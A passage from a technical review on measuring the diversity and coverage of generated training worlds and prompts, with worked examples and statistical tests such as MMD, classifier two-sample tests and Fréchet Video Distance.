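*CADMA* (2026), from Queen Mary University of London and the University of Bedfordshire, raises a further objection to coverage. A ball counts as covered whether it contains one generated sample or a hundred, and one sample can lie inside many balls. A few well-placed samples can therefore make a large part of the reference set look covered.

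To fix this, they let each generated sample count for only one reference sample. They take reference and generated sets of equal size and list every pair in which the generated sample lies inside the reference sample's ball. A standard algorithm finds the largest one-to-one matching among those pairs. The *capacity-aware coverage* is the share of reference samples that are matched. The researchers also cap every ball's radius at the average radius, so that isolated reference samples do not get very large balls.

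An invented case with 500 reference and 500 generated kitchens shows the difference. The reference set has 80 narrow galley kitchens, 35 kitchens with an island and 385 others. The generator makes 2 galleys, 113 islands and 385 others. If the two generated galleys lie in the middle of the galley cluster, inside all 80 balls, and the 385 others pair off perfectly, ordinary coverage is 100%. But the matching can pair only 2 galleys, 35 islands and the 385 others, or 422 of 500 (84.4%).

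The unmatched items on each side give two diagnostic scores. Here, 78 reference galleys are inside covered regions but have no partner, a failure the researchers call *mode dropping*. Another 78 generated islands have no partner, which they call *mode collapse*. Each score is 15.6%.

One test of capacity-aware coverage gradually moved generated samples out of six clusters of points into a seventh, so the correct coverage fell from 1 to 1/7. Similar tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and others replaced the missing samples with outliers. Over four tests, ordinary coverage missed the correct value by 0.209 on average, capacity-aware coverage by 0.027, and a rival method called ClippedCoverage by 0.035. ClippedCoverage was slightly more accurate than capacity-aware coverage in one test.

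Nobody knows the correct value for a real generator, and these tests did not involve interactive worlds. The matching also treats the reference set's proportions as ideal, so if a designer wants more fires than the reference set has, the extra fires count as mode collapse.

### Checking combinations with covering arrays

If the auditor has labelled each world with attributes, a *covering array* can serve as a checklist for finding missing combinations of features, which distances between embeddings do not identify. A covering array is a set of rows, one per world, in which every pair of values from two different attributes appears together in at least one row.

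Suppose each kitchen is bright or dark, has a dry or wet floor, and is empty or has a person in it. Here are two sets of four kitchens:

| | Repetitive set | Covering array |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | bright, dry, empty | bright, dry, empty |
| Kitchen 2 | bright, dry, empty | bright, wet, person |
| Kitchen 3 | dark, wet, person | dark, dry, person |
| Kitchen 4 | dark, wet, person | dark, wet, empty |

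Both sets are balanced on every attribute, with half the kitchens dark, half wet and half containing a person. But the repetitive set contains only 6 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so a robot trained on it could learn that wet floors occur only in the dark. The covering array contains all 12 pairs but lacks a dark, wet kitchen with a person in it, which is probably the combination a household robot's designer would worry about most. An array that covers every triple of values needs at least eight kitchens.

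The 1,170 environments in *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) have the kind of labels this check needs. They cover seven fields, from data engineering to quantum computing, and are built for agents that work with files and programs. In one, the agent has to rebuild a retail company's database from six months of messy records. A program first creates the complete, correct records and then damages them according to a plan that it stores.

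Hu and colleagues label every environment on 19 axes, including its scale, the stages of work, the tools the agent needs and the class of damage. They argue that the axes that matter for training are those that change what the agent must repair, how, and through which files. An auditor could use the labels to check whether each class of damage occurs at each scale. If duplicate records appeared only in small databases, for example, an agent might never learn to look for them in large ones.

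The 19 axes form 171 pairs. Suppose each axis has four values and every environment takes one value per axis. That gives 2,736 value pairs and about 275 billion complete combinations. Each environment covers 171 value pairs, so even 123 environments with randomly picked values would, on average, leave fewer than one value pair missing. A collection of 1,170 environments could easily cover every value pair but only a negligible share of the complete combinations.

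These labels are reliable because the program that damages the records also lists the damage. In a Genie 3 kitchen, a human or machine judge would have to decide whether the floor is wet, and one mistaken label can count a pair as covered when the generator has never produced it.

### A diversity audit in detail

*TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete procedure for its diversity audit, including every constant. Each of its 520 environments is a Python program that generates an image and a question about it, then checks the answer. A model might have to read a clock, follow a maze or count hidden objects. The model cannot move around in the image, so the audit scores single images with questions, which are much simpler than explorable worlds.

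The researchers sampled each environment at four of its ten difficulty levels, with four random seeds per level, for 8,320 samples in all. They extracted three signals from each sample. The first is a *perceptual hash*, a string of 256 bits that comes out similar for similar-looking images. The second is the wording of the question with its numbers standardised, and the third is a rough class for the answer. They then combined the signals into three scores:

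| Score | Signals and their weights | What a low value flags | Weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed diversity | Images 0.45, wording 0.25, answers 0.30 | Seeds that give nearly identical problems | 0.55 |
| Level diversity | Images 0.55, wording 0.30, foreground pixels 0.15 | Difficulty levels that change only hidden settings | 0.35 |
| Difference from other environments | 0 for a near-duplicate, otherwise 1 | Two programs that make nearly the same problem | 0.10 |

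An environment counts as a near-duplicate only if its hashes, thumbnail images and question wording all closely resemble those of another environment at the easiest level. A total of at least 0.65 earns an A, at least 0.50 a B, and at least 0.35 a C. Of the 520 environments, 435 received an A or a B.

The grades depend on the weights. An environment with the median seed diversity of 0.690, the median level diversity of 0.541 and no near-duplicate gets a total of 0.669 and an A. If the researchers had swapped the weights for seed diversity (0.55) and level diversity (0.35), the same environment would get 0.639 and a B. Having a near-duplicate lowers the total by only 0.10, so an environment that nearly copies another would still get 0.74 and an A if it had a seed diversity of 0.9 and a level diversity of 0.7.

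Yang and colleagues call the constants "coarse reporting choices" and say they chose them to make the spread of grades informative for this collection. The training program does not use these constants. The audit also saves every raw signal, so anyone can inspect a flagged environment without relying on its grade.

The published source code for the clock environment shows that variety in the images can be irrelevant. At the two hardest levels, the program sometimes generates a question about how many times the hands overlap in 6, 12 or 24 hours. The picture shows a clock at a random time, which doesn't affect the answer. Different clock faces therefore raise the image signal, even though this kind of question has only three versions.

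### Do the scores predict what an agent learns?

Training on the TRON environments raised the average benchmark scores of three vision-language models by 2.5 to 3.1 points. This result is for the whole collection, so it does not show whether environments graded A improved the models more than those graded C.

The researchers came closer to testing variety when they trained one of the models on single categories of environment, such as geometry or counting. Those versions averaged between 52.8 and 54.6 on the benchmarks, and the version trained on all five categories averaged 55.2. But the broader run lasted 330 training steps and the narrower ones 200 or fewer, so the extra training may explain the difference. The maze results are more informative because they show that an environment's appearance was a poor guide to what the model learned from it. Training on mathematics raised the model's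 score on a maze test by 20 points, while training on spatial problems that included mazes raised it by 16.7.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, make the same complaint about diversity measures that compare task descriptions or code, such as the embedding filters in the previous section. They assembled 200 environments in which an agent works from images, including first-person rooms with locked doors, sliding-block puzzles and poker. They held out 30 for testing and gave every training run the same 7,680 samples. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as they added environment types.

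They then selected environments by the abilities an agent needs in them. For each environment they collected 40 attempts, half from a small model and half from a stronger one. GPT-5 broke the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position", which the researchers merged into 72 core abilities. Their method adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the largest

gain = new abilities − redundancy − conflict

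Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to the most similar environment already in the set. Conflict measures how far training on the candidate would push the model's parameters in the opposite direction to training on one already chosen. The method stops when the set covers all the core abilities, which took 30 environments. The smaller of their two models then scored as follows on the 30 test environments:

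| Training set | Environments | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random, balanced over human-made categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Full selection method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Method without redundancy term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Method without conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |

The full method also did best with the larger model. The last row is the most useful for judging coverage scores, because it shows that even complete coverage of a sensible list of abilities did not guarantee good training. Under the method's stopping rule, the set in that row should also cover every core ability, yet it did little better than the random set on single-turn tasks and slightly worse on multi-turn tasks.

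The comparison with all 170 environments is less conclusive. The total was 7,680 samples, so each of the 170 got about 45, while each of the selected 30 got 256. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training, so a larger budget might favour the larger set. They also drew up the list of abilities from all 200 environments, including the 30 test ones, which may have given their method a small advantage.

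*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tests pairwise distance and coverage more directly, using simulated people as practice partners for robots. Eight models of human drivers shared a motorway with a learning car, and six models of a human hand passed objects to a learning robot. The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each partner, then tested it with the whole range of partners, refitted to different human data.

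They then measured how much reward a developer would lose by choosing the training partner by its score. They express this loss, called *regret*, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst partners, so 0 means the developer chose the best partner and 1 the worst. They repeated the scoring with different ways of turning movements into numbers. For pairwise distance, the favoured partner was the one whose variety was closest to that of real people.

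| Task and representation | Regret with coverage | Regret with pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, neural-network features (9 settings) | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Driving, principal components (7 settings) | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Handover, neural-network features (9 settings) | 1.00 in eight, 0.00 in one | 0.02 or less in eight, 1.00 in one |
| Handover, principal components (5 settings) | 1.00 | 0.07 |

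In the handover task, choosing by coverage gave the worst partner in 13 of 14 settings. Pairwise distance worked well in that task, but in the driving task its regret varied between 0.01 and 0.85 when only the size of the neural network that produced the features changed. None of the scores tested was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

Cars sometimes learned more from training among more erratic drivers. Three drivers learned from human data crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations, far more often than drivers that followed hand-written rules. But cars trained among them coped well with the rule-following drivers, while cars trained among rule-followers tended to struggle with the drivers learned from human data. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult encounters made the cars more robust. However, two sets of drivers that accelerated at random crashed in over 90% of simulations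 and made poor training partners. Measured with principal components, their pairwise distances were about 380 and 1,470 times as far from the human figure as that of the best rule-followers, but with neural-network features they were only a little over twice as far.

With only eight and six candidates, one unusual partner can greatly change a regret figure, and the final tests used simulated people. The same procedure would work for a world generator. A developer could produce several sets of worlds with different scores, train copies of one agent on each for the same number of steps, and test them all on worlds from another source. If choosing by a score repeatedly led to one of the sets that trained better agents, the score would be worth using for that agent and kind of task.

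## Is it enough to check the prompts?

All the scores in the previous section require generating and inspecting a sample of finished worlds. Prompts are much easier to examine. They are short, and a computer can search a million of them for the word "fire" in seconds and return an exact count. The designer also controls them directly, and can quickly add more for cluttered kitchens if the list has too few. Reading the whole list gives the prompt distribution, q(c), without sampling error.

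Checking the prompts gives only a guess at p(w | c), the probability that a prompt c yields a particular world w. The model fills in details that the prompt leaves open and sometimes fails to produce what the prompt specifies. Things that were not in any prompt can also appear during a rollout.

### Details the prompt leaves open

A prompt for "a table in a living room" doesn't specify the table's material, but the picture has to show one. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls such unrequested details "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white.

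*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross et al., 2025) measured these defaults in four image generators. It used plain prompts for 30 kinds of everyday object, then added one attribute at a time, such as "glass" or "metal". The plain prompts gave mostly wooden tables and passenger planes, with few or no military planes, but the models could make glass tables and military planes when the prompt named them. A designer who wants glass tables therefore probably has to ask for them.

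A setting that makes a model follow its prompts more closely can also make its default output even less varied. When Teotia and colleagues raised this setting from 2 to 7.5 in one model, its score for producing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, but its score for variety under plain prompts fell from 0.839 to 0.802. They could inspect the training images for one version of that model, and the balance of attributes in those images had a correlation of 0.85 with the balance in its default output. Exceptions included flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output.

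New seeds may not add much variety either. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues found surprisingly little visual variation when they sampled two fast image generators repeatedly with the same prompt. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem in video generators.

Speeding up a video model can make its output less varied. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compares the video generator Wan2.1 with a faster copy that needs only four steps. Over 320 prompts, an embedding-based score for variety was 0.5005 for the original and 0.3374 for the copy. A prompt audit would give identical results for both. Such speedups are useful to developers of generators that must respond to a player in real time.

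An auditor can at least list what each prompt leaves open. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to write image prompts that omit details such as the viewpoint or time of day, and to name the omissions. Applying the same procedure to a designer's existing prompts would produce a list of defaults to check in the generated worlds.

### Separating the prompts' variety from the model's

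A varied sample can come from varied prompts, from a model that varies its output, or from both. The Vendi score cannot distinguish between these causes. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into two factors.

The auditor first makes the usual table of similarities between worlds, K_X, and a second table of similarities between their prompts, K_T. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a third, in which a pair counts as alike only if both the worlds and the prompts are alike. Dividing each table by the number of worlds, n, and taking the entropy of its eigenvalues gives H(X) for the worlds, H(T) for the prompts and H(X,T) for the combined table. The two factors are

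Conditional Vendi = exp(H(X,T) − H(T))

Information Vendi = exp(H(X) + H(T) − H(X,T))

Multiplying them adds the exponents. H(X,T) and H(T) cancel, which leaves exp(H(X)), the ordinary Vendi score:

Vendi = Conditional Vendi × Information Vendi

*Conditional Vendi* measures the variety that remains among worlds with similar prompts, and is 1 if the prompt fully determines the world. *Information Vendi* measures how strongly the worlds depend on the prompts, and is 1 if the prompts make no difference.

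Suppose a designer writes 20 unrelated kitchen prompts and generates 20 worlds from each. Generator A has one default kitchen per prompt, so it makes 20 copies of each of 20 kitchens. All three tables then have 20 equal non-zero eigenvalues, and each entropy is ln 20. Conditional Vendi is 20/20 = 1 and Information Vendi is 20 × 20/20 = 20. Here is how A compares with two other invented generators, if different kitchens have nothing in common:

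| Generator | Vendi | Conditional Vendi | Information Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one default kitchen per prompt | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| B: the same 20 kitchens for every prompt | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| C: 20 different kitchens for each prompt | 400 | 20 | 20 |

A and B have the same Vendi score but need different fixes. More prompts would help A, but B would produce the same 20 kitchens no matter how many prompts the designer wrote.

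Jalali and colleagues tested the split on an image generator with up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts referred only to "an animal", adding more kinds raised both the Vendi score and Conditional Vendi. When the prompts specified the kind of animal, the Vendi score still rose but Conditional Vendi barely changed, as it should, because the extra variety came from the prompts.

Conditional Vendi also differed widely between subjects. For one image generator, it was 82.81 for prompts about dogs and 21.29 for prompts about airplanes. A single score for a whole prompt list can hide such differences. If the prompts fall into clearly separate groups, the overall score is roughly the weighted geometric mean of the groups' own Vendi scores, so two equally common groups that score 100 and 1 have an overall score of about 10.

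Jalali and colleagues list as an advantage that their score doesn't require several seeds per prompt. Skipping the repeats works only if the list contains many similar prompts, whose worlds can serve as repeats. With one world from each of the 20 unrelated prompts, Conditional Vendi would be 1 for generators A, B and C. If the prompts are similar, though, some of the difference between "a kitchen at breakfast" and "a kitchen at dinner" would count as the model's own variety.

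The score also needs a large sample. In tests on captioned photographs, it had not converged at 25,000 samples, though a version that keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues converged before 15,000. An audit of 1,000 kitchens could use the score to compare two generators on the same prompts, but should not report it as a fixed property of either.

### Requests the model does not fulfil

All four image generators in *DIMCIM* did badly when asked for a bed "without pillows" or "without blanket", and drew them anyway. A prompt that ends "with no pets" is therefore poor evidence that the kitchen has none. Some models also struggled to produce an attribute on request even though they produced it by default. For example, one often drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when the prompt specified closed wings.

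Video generators misread prompts too. In *Anchored Video Generation*, Hassan, Van Delft and colleagues (2025) show a model generating a roasted chicken for the prompt "a chicken tasting the sauce". They warn that diversity scores can count such mistakes as variety. An auditor should therefore check that each world matches its prompt before counting it towards the generator's variety.

Unusual requests are harder still. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four image and four video generators on 80 everyday tasks that need a tool. Each task came with one *regular* tool, two *unconventional* tools that would work (such as a heavy book for driving in a nail), and two *impossible* tools that would not (such as a sponge for cutting a carrot). *Predictive* prompts left the generator to predict the result, while *descriptive* prompts stated it, including the failure if the tool was impossible.

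Human judges answered a checklist for each video, with questions such as whether the object ended in the right state and whether the motion was continuous. The table gives the percentage of these interaction checks that the videos passed, first with the outcome stated and then without it:

| Video generator | Regular tool | Unconventional tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 56 / 47 | 29 / 34 | 27 / 20 |
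| Wan 2.2 | 58 / 51 | 36 / 28 | 26 / 30 |
| Sora 2 | 70 / 72 | 46 / 49 | 47 / 45 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79 / 80 | 45 / 47 | 44 / 42 |

When the outcome was written into the prompt, the four generators failed on average 34% of the checks for regular tools, 61% for unconventional tools and 64% for impossible ones. These are percentages of checks, not videos, because one video can pass some checks and fail others. Stating the outcome made little difference on average. Each kind of prompt had its own checklist, so small differences between results for the two kinds of prompt mean little.

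Li and colleagues conclude that the models often revert to familiar patterns from their training data. In one kind of failure, a walnut cracks when a soft tool touches it with no visible force. A designer might add 200 prompts in which someone tries and fails to crack a walnut with a sponge. A prompt audit would count these as 200 lessons in choosing a suitable tool, but an agent might learn from some of the resulting worlds that sponges crack walnuts.

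The tests used short clips that nobody could steer, so the percentages should not be applied to Genie 3 or Genie 4. In an interactive world, the agent would pick up the sponge itself and the generator would have to predict the result. That is closer to the predictive setting, where the video generators also did badly with unusual tools.

### Surprises after the opening scene

The ghost in the Genie 2 garden was not in any prompt. Later frames also depend on what the player does, so one prompt can lead to many events that it doesn't describe.

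Even without a player, the first image does not determine the rest of the video. Hassan and colleagues fixed the first image and changed only the seed for the video that followed. The resulting videos had diversity scores of 0.240 and 0.348 for two models, compared with 0.539 and 0.513 when the first image changed too. Li and colleagues also observed in their video tests that small early errors can grow over the following frames.

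It is harder to establish how often unrequested things appear in interactive worlds. *WMEval* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do too little to standardise inputs and ways of interacting, so a rate measured for one generator may not be comparable with another's.

Some later events do come from text that an auditor can read. Anything a user types during play, such as "heavy rain", belongs in the prompt log. Some video systems also use a language model to expand a short prompt before generation. The auditor should read the expanded prompt, because it may specify the table's material when the original did not.

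### When a prompt audit is informative

A prompt audit can confirm that nobody requested anything the designer excluded, such as a weapon, if the search also covers synonyms and indirect descriptions. It can also show whether the prompts have the intended mix, such as 30% for kitchens and 10% for garages. Generators usually produce the requested kind of room, so these shares are a reasonable first estimate of the shares among the generated worlds. An auditor can check that estimate on a small sample of worlds.

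Checking the prompts can also reveal gross omissions. If none of 50,000 household prompts mentions stairs, clutter or darkness, the designer has good reason to revise the list before generating any worlds. The worlds may still contain these things, because the model may add them by default. If 500 prompts mention a kitchen fire, that shows only that the designer requested fires.

The auditor has to sample several worlds from each prompt to check claims about details the prompt leaves out, unusual requests, or what happens during play. With only one world per prompt, the auditor cannot tell whether a feature is a fixed default or one of many possibilities.

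### How many prompts, and how many seeds?

In a *two-stage sample*, the auditor draws m prompts at random from the prompt distribution and generates r worlds from each, using different seeds. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of kitchens with a pet. Let pᵢ be the probability of a pet under prompt i, and let B be the variance of pᵢ between prompts. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the variation between seeds within a prompt.

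The average over r seeds estimates pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r. The prompts themselves differ with variance B, so one randomly chosen prompt's average has a total variance of B + W/r. Averaging over m independently chosen prompts divides this by m:

variance of the estimate = B/m + W/(mr)

More seeds shrink only W/(mr). The other term, B/m, stays the same however many worlds the auditor generates from the same prompts.

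In the invented audit, 6.2% of kitchens had a pet. Suppose that one prompt in ten gives a pet in 62% of its worlds and the others never do. Then B is about 0.0346 and W about 0.0236, and the typical error (the square root of the variance) is:

| Prompts (m) | Seeds per prompt (r) | Worlds | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
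| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.2 |

An auditor who draws 20 prompts also has a 12% chance of getting none that ever produces a pet. The auditor would then see no pets, whether they generated 1,000 worlds from those prompts or 100,000.

Hassan and colleagues provide some evidence that differences between prompts matter in practice. They made 25 videos per original prompt, either by changing the seed or by having a language model reword the prompt. Rewording the prompt instead of changing the seed raised the diversity score from 0.578 to 0.816 for one model and from 0.531 to 0.742 for a larger one.

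For a first audit of 1,000 worlds, 500 prompts with two seeds each is a good compromise. It is nearly as accurate as using 1,000 prompts, and it lets the auditor measure how much the seeds matter. If only one of the two kitchens has a pet in a share d of the pairs, W is about d/2. In this example, d should be about 4.7%. The auditor can then generate 50 or more extra worlds from a few prompts where a rare default would be dangerous, but should report them separately so that those prompts don't get too much weight in the overall estimate.

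If the designer will train the agent on exactly 20 prompts, the auditor can include all 20, weighted by how often training uses each. Choosing prompts then adds no error, so extra seeds are the right use of the budget.

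## How can generated worlds be compared with the tasks the designer intended?

An auditor who knows that 6.2% of a generator's kitchens have a pet can't tell whether that is too few until the designer says how many there should be. Often nobody has written that down. A designer may have only a general idea of "realistic, varied homes", and has to turn it into something more definite before any test is possible. It can take three forms:

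| Form of the target | Example | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Table of required shares | Pets in 10% of kitchens, clutter in 40% | Whether each share is further from its target than chance would explain |
| Reference sample | 500 kitchens filmed in real homes, or 500 hand-built tasks | Whether both samples could have come from the same distribution |
| List of required items | Fire, broken glass, a small child | Whether each item occurs at all |

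A list of intended events is the easiest specification to write but supports the weakest claim. One confirmed fire shows that the generator can produce a fire, but a designer who cares how often fires occur needs a table of intended frequencies.

### Checking a table of shares

Suppose the designer wanted pets in 10% of kitchens, and an audit of 1,000 independently generated kitchens found pets in 62. If the true share is p, the number of kitchens with a pet among n has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At the 10% target, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the audit's count is 38 below the mean, or four standard deviations. A generator that met the target would produce a count this low in fewer than one audit in 10,000.

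This calculation assumes that each kitchen came from its own randomly drawn prompt. In the previous section's example, which used 20 prompts with 50 seeds each, the typical error was 4.2 percentage points. With an error that large, a shortfall of 3.8 points could easily be due to chance.

A real table would have many rows. Even if the generator meets every target, an auditor who tests 40 attributes at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. *Holm's procedure* keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if the targets are met) from smallest to largest. To count as a miss, the smallest must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on, until one is too large. The p-value for the pet shortfall would easily fall below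 its threshold.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, used Holm's procedure in a study of eleven video generators that predict driving scenes. They also fixed their main analyses before measuring any test clip, because having many possible analyses makes selective reporting easier. An auditor who chooses the 40 attributes after looking at the kitchens has the same problem, which no correction for 40 tests can fix.

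### Comparing two samples

With a reference sample, the auditor faces the *two-sample problem*, which is to decide whether two distributions P and Q differ, given a sample from each. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual approach. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that P = Q, reduces the difference between the samples to one number, and rejects the hypothesis if a number that large would be rare if P and Q were the same. The test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real difference.

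A *permutation test* measures what chance would produce. If the generated and reference kitchens come from the same distribution, the labels "generated" and "reference" are arbitrary, so swapping them should make no systematic difference. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) gives the steps, which for this audit would be:

1. Compute the distance between the 1,000 generated and 500 reference kitchens.
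2. Shuffle all 1,500 together, deal them into new groups of 1,000 and 500, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, and count how many of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one.

If 12 of them are, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013.

Shuffling treats the kitchens as independent, so the auditor should include only one kitchen per prompt. Both sets of recordings also need to follow the same script of movements. Otherwise, the test may detect a difference in movement even when the kitchens match.

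The permutation test works with any distance, but the choice of distance determines which differences it is likely to find.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, proposed *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It uses a *kernel*, k, which scores the similarity of two embeddings. Let x and x′ be generated kitchens and y and y′ reference kitchens. Then

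MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the distributions match, a generated kitchen resembles reference kitchens as much as it resembles other generated ones, and the three terms cancel.

In the simplest case, the kernel is 1 for two kitchens of the same type and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of type i in the generated and reference distributions. Suppose the only types are "pet" and "no pet", with pets in 6.2% of generated kitchens and 10% of reference ones. Each type's share differs by 0.038, so MMD² is 2 × 0.038², or about 0.0029.

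With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so a large enough sample would reveal any difference that the embedding captures. Real samples can be far too small for this. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) describes tests on audio embeddings in which the researchers removed half of the largest of ten clusters. MMD with standard settings detected the loss because it shifted the sample's average, but failed to detect the remaining difference after the researchers subtracted that shift. They then replaced the deleted recordings with new ones and used a more adaptive version of the test, which detected the remaining difference in 0 of 20 runs with one embedding and 50 of 50 with another. An audit that uses a single embedding may therefore report "no significant difference" only because that embedding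 was the wrong choice.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test trains a classifier to guess whether a kitchen is generated or real. The auditor labels the kitchens, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = correct guesses / n

where n is the number of kitchens held back. If the distributions are the same, nothing can beat guessing in the long run, and for large n the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 500 kitchens held back, an accuracy above about 53.7% is significant at the 5% level.

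Suppose the samples are of equal size and differ only in their pets. The best rule is to guess "reference" when there is a pet and "generated" when there isn't. It is right for 10% of reference kitchens and 93.8% of generated ones, or 51.9% overall. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test at the 5% level:

power = Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's accuracy minus ½, which is 0.019, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 kitchens held back for testing, the power is only 21%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,300 test kitchens, even if the classifier had already learned the best possible rule. Counting pets in 1,000 kitchens and comparing the count with a table gave a clear answer because the auditor already knew what to look for.

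The classifier is more useful when the auditor doesn't know where the samples differ. The held-back kitchens that it labels most confidently show those differences, much as clustering the pooled samples does. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also found that it reliably detects large differences. With 201 held-back examples, it distinguished positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of runs.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the classifier test can't use the whole sample for the final measurement, which makes it unsuitable for small data sets, and that counting right and wrong guesses gives it low power. As with clustering, a slight difference in picture smoothness can also dominate the result, and the classifier may then reach 100% accuracy without using anything about the kitchens.

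### The Fréchet distance

Video researchers most often use the *Fréchet distance*, which summarises each sample of embeddings by its mean, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. For generated worlds g and reference worlds r,

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

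This formula gives the exact distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. For other shapes it can miss large differences, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out. Suppose half of the generated kitchens are 1 metre narrower than average and half are 1 metre wider. In the reference sample, three quarters have exactly the average width, one eighth are 2 metres narrower and one eighth are 2 metres wider. Both samples have the same mean width and a standard deviation of 1 metre, so their Fréchet distance is zero, although no width appears in both samples.

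The score also depends on the sample size. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an example with 2,048-dimensional Gaussian data in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked distributions in the wrong order. This bias matters when a developer ranks generators by their raw scores, but it does not invalidate a permutation test, because the shuffled groups are the same sizes as the original groups.

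### How reliable are these distances for video?

*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) introduced the *Fréchet Video Distance*, or FVD. FVD usually takes its embeddings from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. Developers still use it for interactive worlds, including the playable first-person shooters in *SCOPE* (2026).

In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) tested the Gaussian assumption on eleven video datasets and strongly rejected it on every one. They compared FVD with their own metric, JEDi, which applies MMD to embeddings from a different video network, V-JEPA. On one dataset of human actions, FVD needed about 4,350 clips to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips, while JEDi needed 700. An audit with only 500 reference kitchens would probably be too small for either metric.

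They then blurred real test videos and measured the distance to real training videos:

| Score (lower means closer) | No blur | Light blur | Medium blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVD | 64.7 | 60.4 | 65.6 | 86.7 |
| JEDi | 0.411 | 0.627 | 1.142 | 1.630 |

Light blur improved the FVD score. JEDi also agreed better than FVD with people's judgements of quality, but the survey that collected those judgements was small, with 24 videos from each of two datasets, and it used real videos with artificial distortions.

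Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain part of the problem with FVD. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space. In one test, they made real videos flicker by applying a different random motion blur to each frame. With the I3D network, the ten main directions for appearance accounted for 66% of the resulting distance and the ten main directions for flicker accounted for 27%, though the two groups can overlap. With VideoMAE-v2, the figures were 18% and 61%. An agent has to learn what happens after it acts, so a score that mostly reflects the appearance of single frames is a poor choice for evaluating training worlds.

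The same method can show what is wrong with a generator. When Lee and Kim compared a generator's images with ordinary photographs, one direction accounted for 24% of the distance between them. That direction ranged from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images were towards the simple end. The designer of a household robot could act on this finding much more easily than on a total score of 14.6.

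Other developers have reached mixed verdicts on FVD. *ShadowDancer* (2026) leaves it out for robot videos because there are too few for a stable estimate, and the benchmark *WorldArena* (2026) replaces it with MMD on V-JEPA embeddings. *MAD* (2026) reports that FVD does not strictly follow human preference for driving videos, but its smaller model had a worse FVD than both alternatives, so its developers had a reason to discount the score. Almost all of this evidence concerns picture quality in short clips, so it does not show how well any of these distances would detect that a model such as Genie 4 made too few cluttered kitchens.

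All three distances also compare whole pools of worlds, so they can miss worlds that don't match their prompts. For example, if prompts for a kitchen with a cat and prompts for a kitchen with a dog are equally common, a generator that always swaps the two animals could still match the reference pool perfectly.

### Why a missing rare type barely registers

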